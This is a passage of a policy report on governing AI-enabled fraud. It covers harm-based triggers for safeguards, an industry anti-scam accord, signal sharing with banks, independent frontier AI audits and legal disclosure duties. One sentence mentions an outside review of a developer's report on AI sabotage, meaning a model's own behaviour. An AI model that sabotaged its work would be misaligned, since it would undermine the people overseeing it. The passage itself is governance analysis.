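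A developer could instead tie its fraud safeguards to observed harm. For example, it might promise to add a safeguard within 60 days, and publish the reasons for its choice, if its investigators confirmed that scammers had contacted 10,000 people in a quarter. The dating apps alone would have passed this hypothetical limit within two weeks.

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's contains such a rule, but parts of one exist. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) said that the teams enforcing its usage policies pass what they learn to the safety teams upstream. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also records its reasons for accepting a model's remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. A set number of confirmed victims could be one of those conditions. Anthropic's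 2026 rules on weapons drew partly on misuse it had caught, so this kind of feedback can change a policy even without a formal trigger.

A harm trigger has two weaknesses. It takes effect only after people have been harmed, and a company that investigates less will find fewer victims and may never reach the limit. Counting victims reported by banks and police would reduce the second problem.

### Sharing signals with banks and platforms

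Eleven companies signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud in Vienna on 16 March 2026, promising to share threat intelligence and coordinate their defences. The signatories were Google, Adobe, Amazon, Levi Strauss, LinkedIn, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest and Target (Courington, 2026, *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*). Google's main argument was that scammers coordinate better than the platforms trying to stop them, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*.

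The accord is voluntary. Its signatories include no banks or phone companies, which see the payments and carry the text messages, and Anthropic hasn't signed either. Announcements made at a signing can't show whether the information sharing works. Individual cases are better evidence, such as the WhatsApp tip that led OpenAI to the network near Poipet.

AI companies also need to share information with one another. INTERPOL (2026) warned at the same summit that fake video, audio and chatbots make it easier for criminals to impersonate people their victims trust. A scammer may get each of these from a different company, as the dating-app studio did with its pictures and text, and then no single developer will see the whole scheme.

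Sharing information with banks could also help show how much AI adds to scam losses. If a developer passed on the account numbers and wallet addresses it found in confirmed scam conversations, banks could measure the losses from scams that used AI by adding up the payments to those accounts and wallets. Researchers would still have to compare these scams with similar ones run without AI.

The main danger is to honest users. If a developer shared every flagged conversation from the worked example, more than 99% of the people it reported would be innocent. It should share only the flagged conversations that a person has confirmed as misuse.

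### Audits with a wider scope

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine frontier developers using confidential information. Their scope for misuse is much wider than the companies' own lists, and includes fraud, large-scale disinformation and violent crime as well as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The list is open-ended but doesn't mention surveillance, and "criminal activity" wouldn't clearly cover a government that spies on its citizens legally.

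They judge that company policies and the laws in California and New York only partly include misuse, whereas the EU code includes it fully. But they rate misuse as a single class. None of the code's four named risks is fraud, conventional weapons or surveillance, so the "fully" rating doesn't show that the code requires safeguards against those three.

An auditor would check whether a company's claims are true, then compare its practice with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Only the comparison with best practice is likely to expose a missing domain. A company that never promised a fraud safeguard, and has no legal duty to provide one, would pass the other checks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against, so somebody would first have to write a standard for fraud.

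The proposal has four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level usually takes a few weeks and gives auditors limited internal information about one AI system. At the second level, auditors spend months and can read records of governance decisions, study past incidents and interview staff. They could find out whether a company ever considered a fraud threshold, which outsiders can only infer. They could also measure how often its filters flag honest people. The two highest levels weren't yet feasible in January 2026.

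Early pilots have been at the lowest level. One was METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, which concerned the model's own behaviour rather than misuse by customers. Brundage and colleagues also found that outside assessments rarely examine platform-level controls, which make up most of developers' defences against fraud.

Widening the scope of audits wouldn't remove all their limits. An auditor who checks only the main product could give a good report while another channel, like Anthropic's contractor platforms, has no protection. Auditors who depend on a few large clients may go easy on them. The proposal also covers only models with private weights, so it can't address offenders who switch to open-weight models.

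### Legal duties

The law has already led OpenAI to include manipulation in its legal framework, after dropping it from its voluntary one. So far this has had little practical effect, because OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks in the legal framework but not yet for manipulation.

Legislators could get more from duties that don't depend on a threshold. They could require developers to publish, for each domain, how many people were reached by confirmed misuse, how long the company took to stop it, and how often it wrongly restricted honest users. This would burden developers less than delaying releases, and would supply much of the evidence that both sides of the argument lack. The law would also have to let someone check a sample, to keep companies from reporting low numbers because they hadn't looked.

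A law could also require developers of open-weight models, who have no accounts to monitor, to test their models. They would have to do this before release, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Developers abroad might ignore the requirement.

For surveillance, a legal duty on the agency would usually protect people better than one on the developer, at least where courts enforce it.
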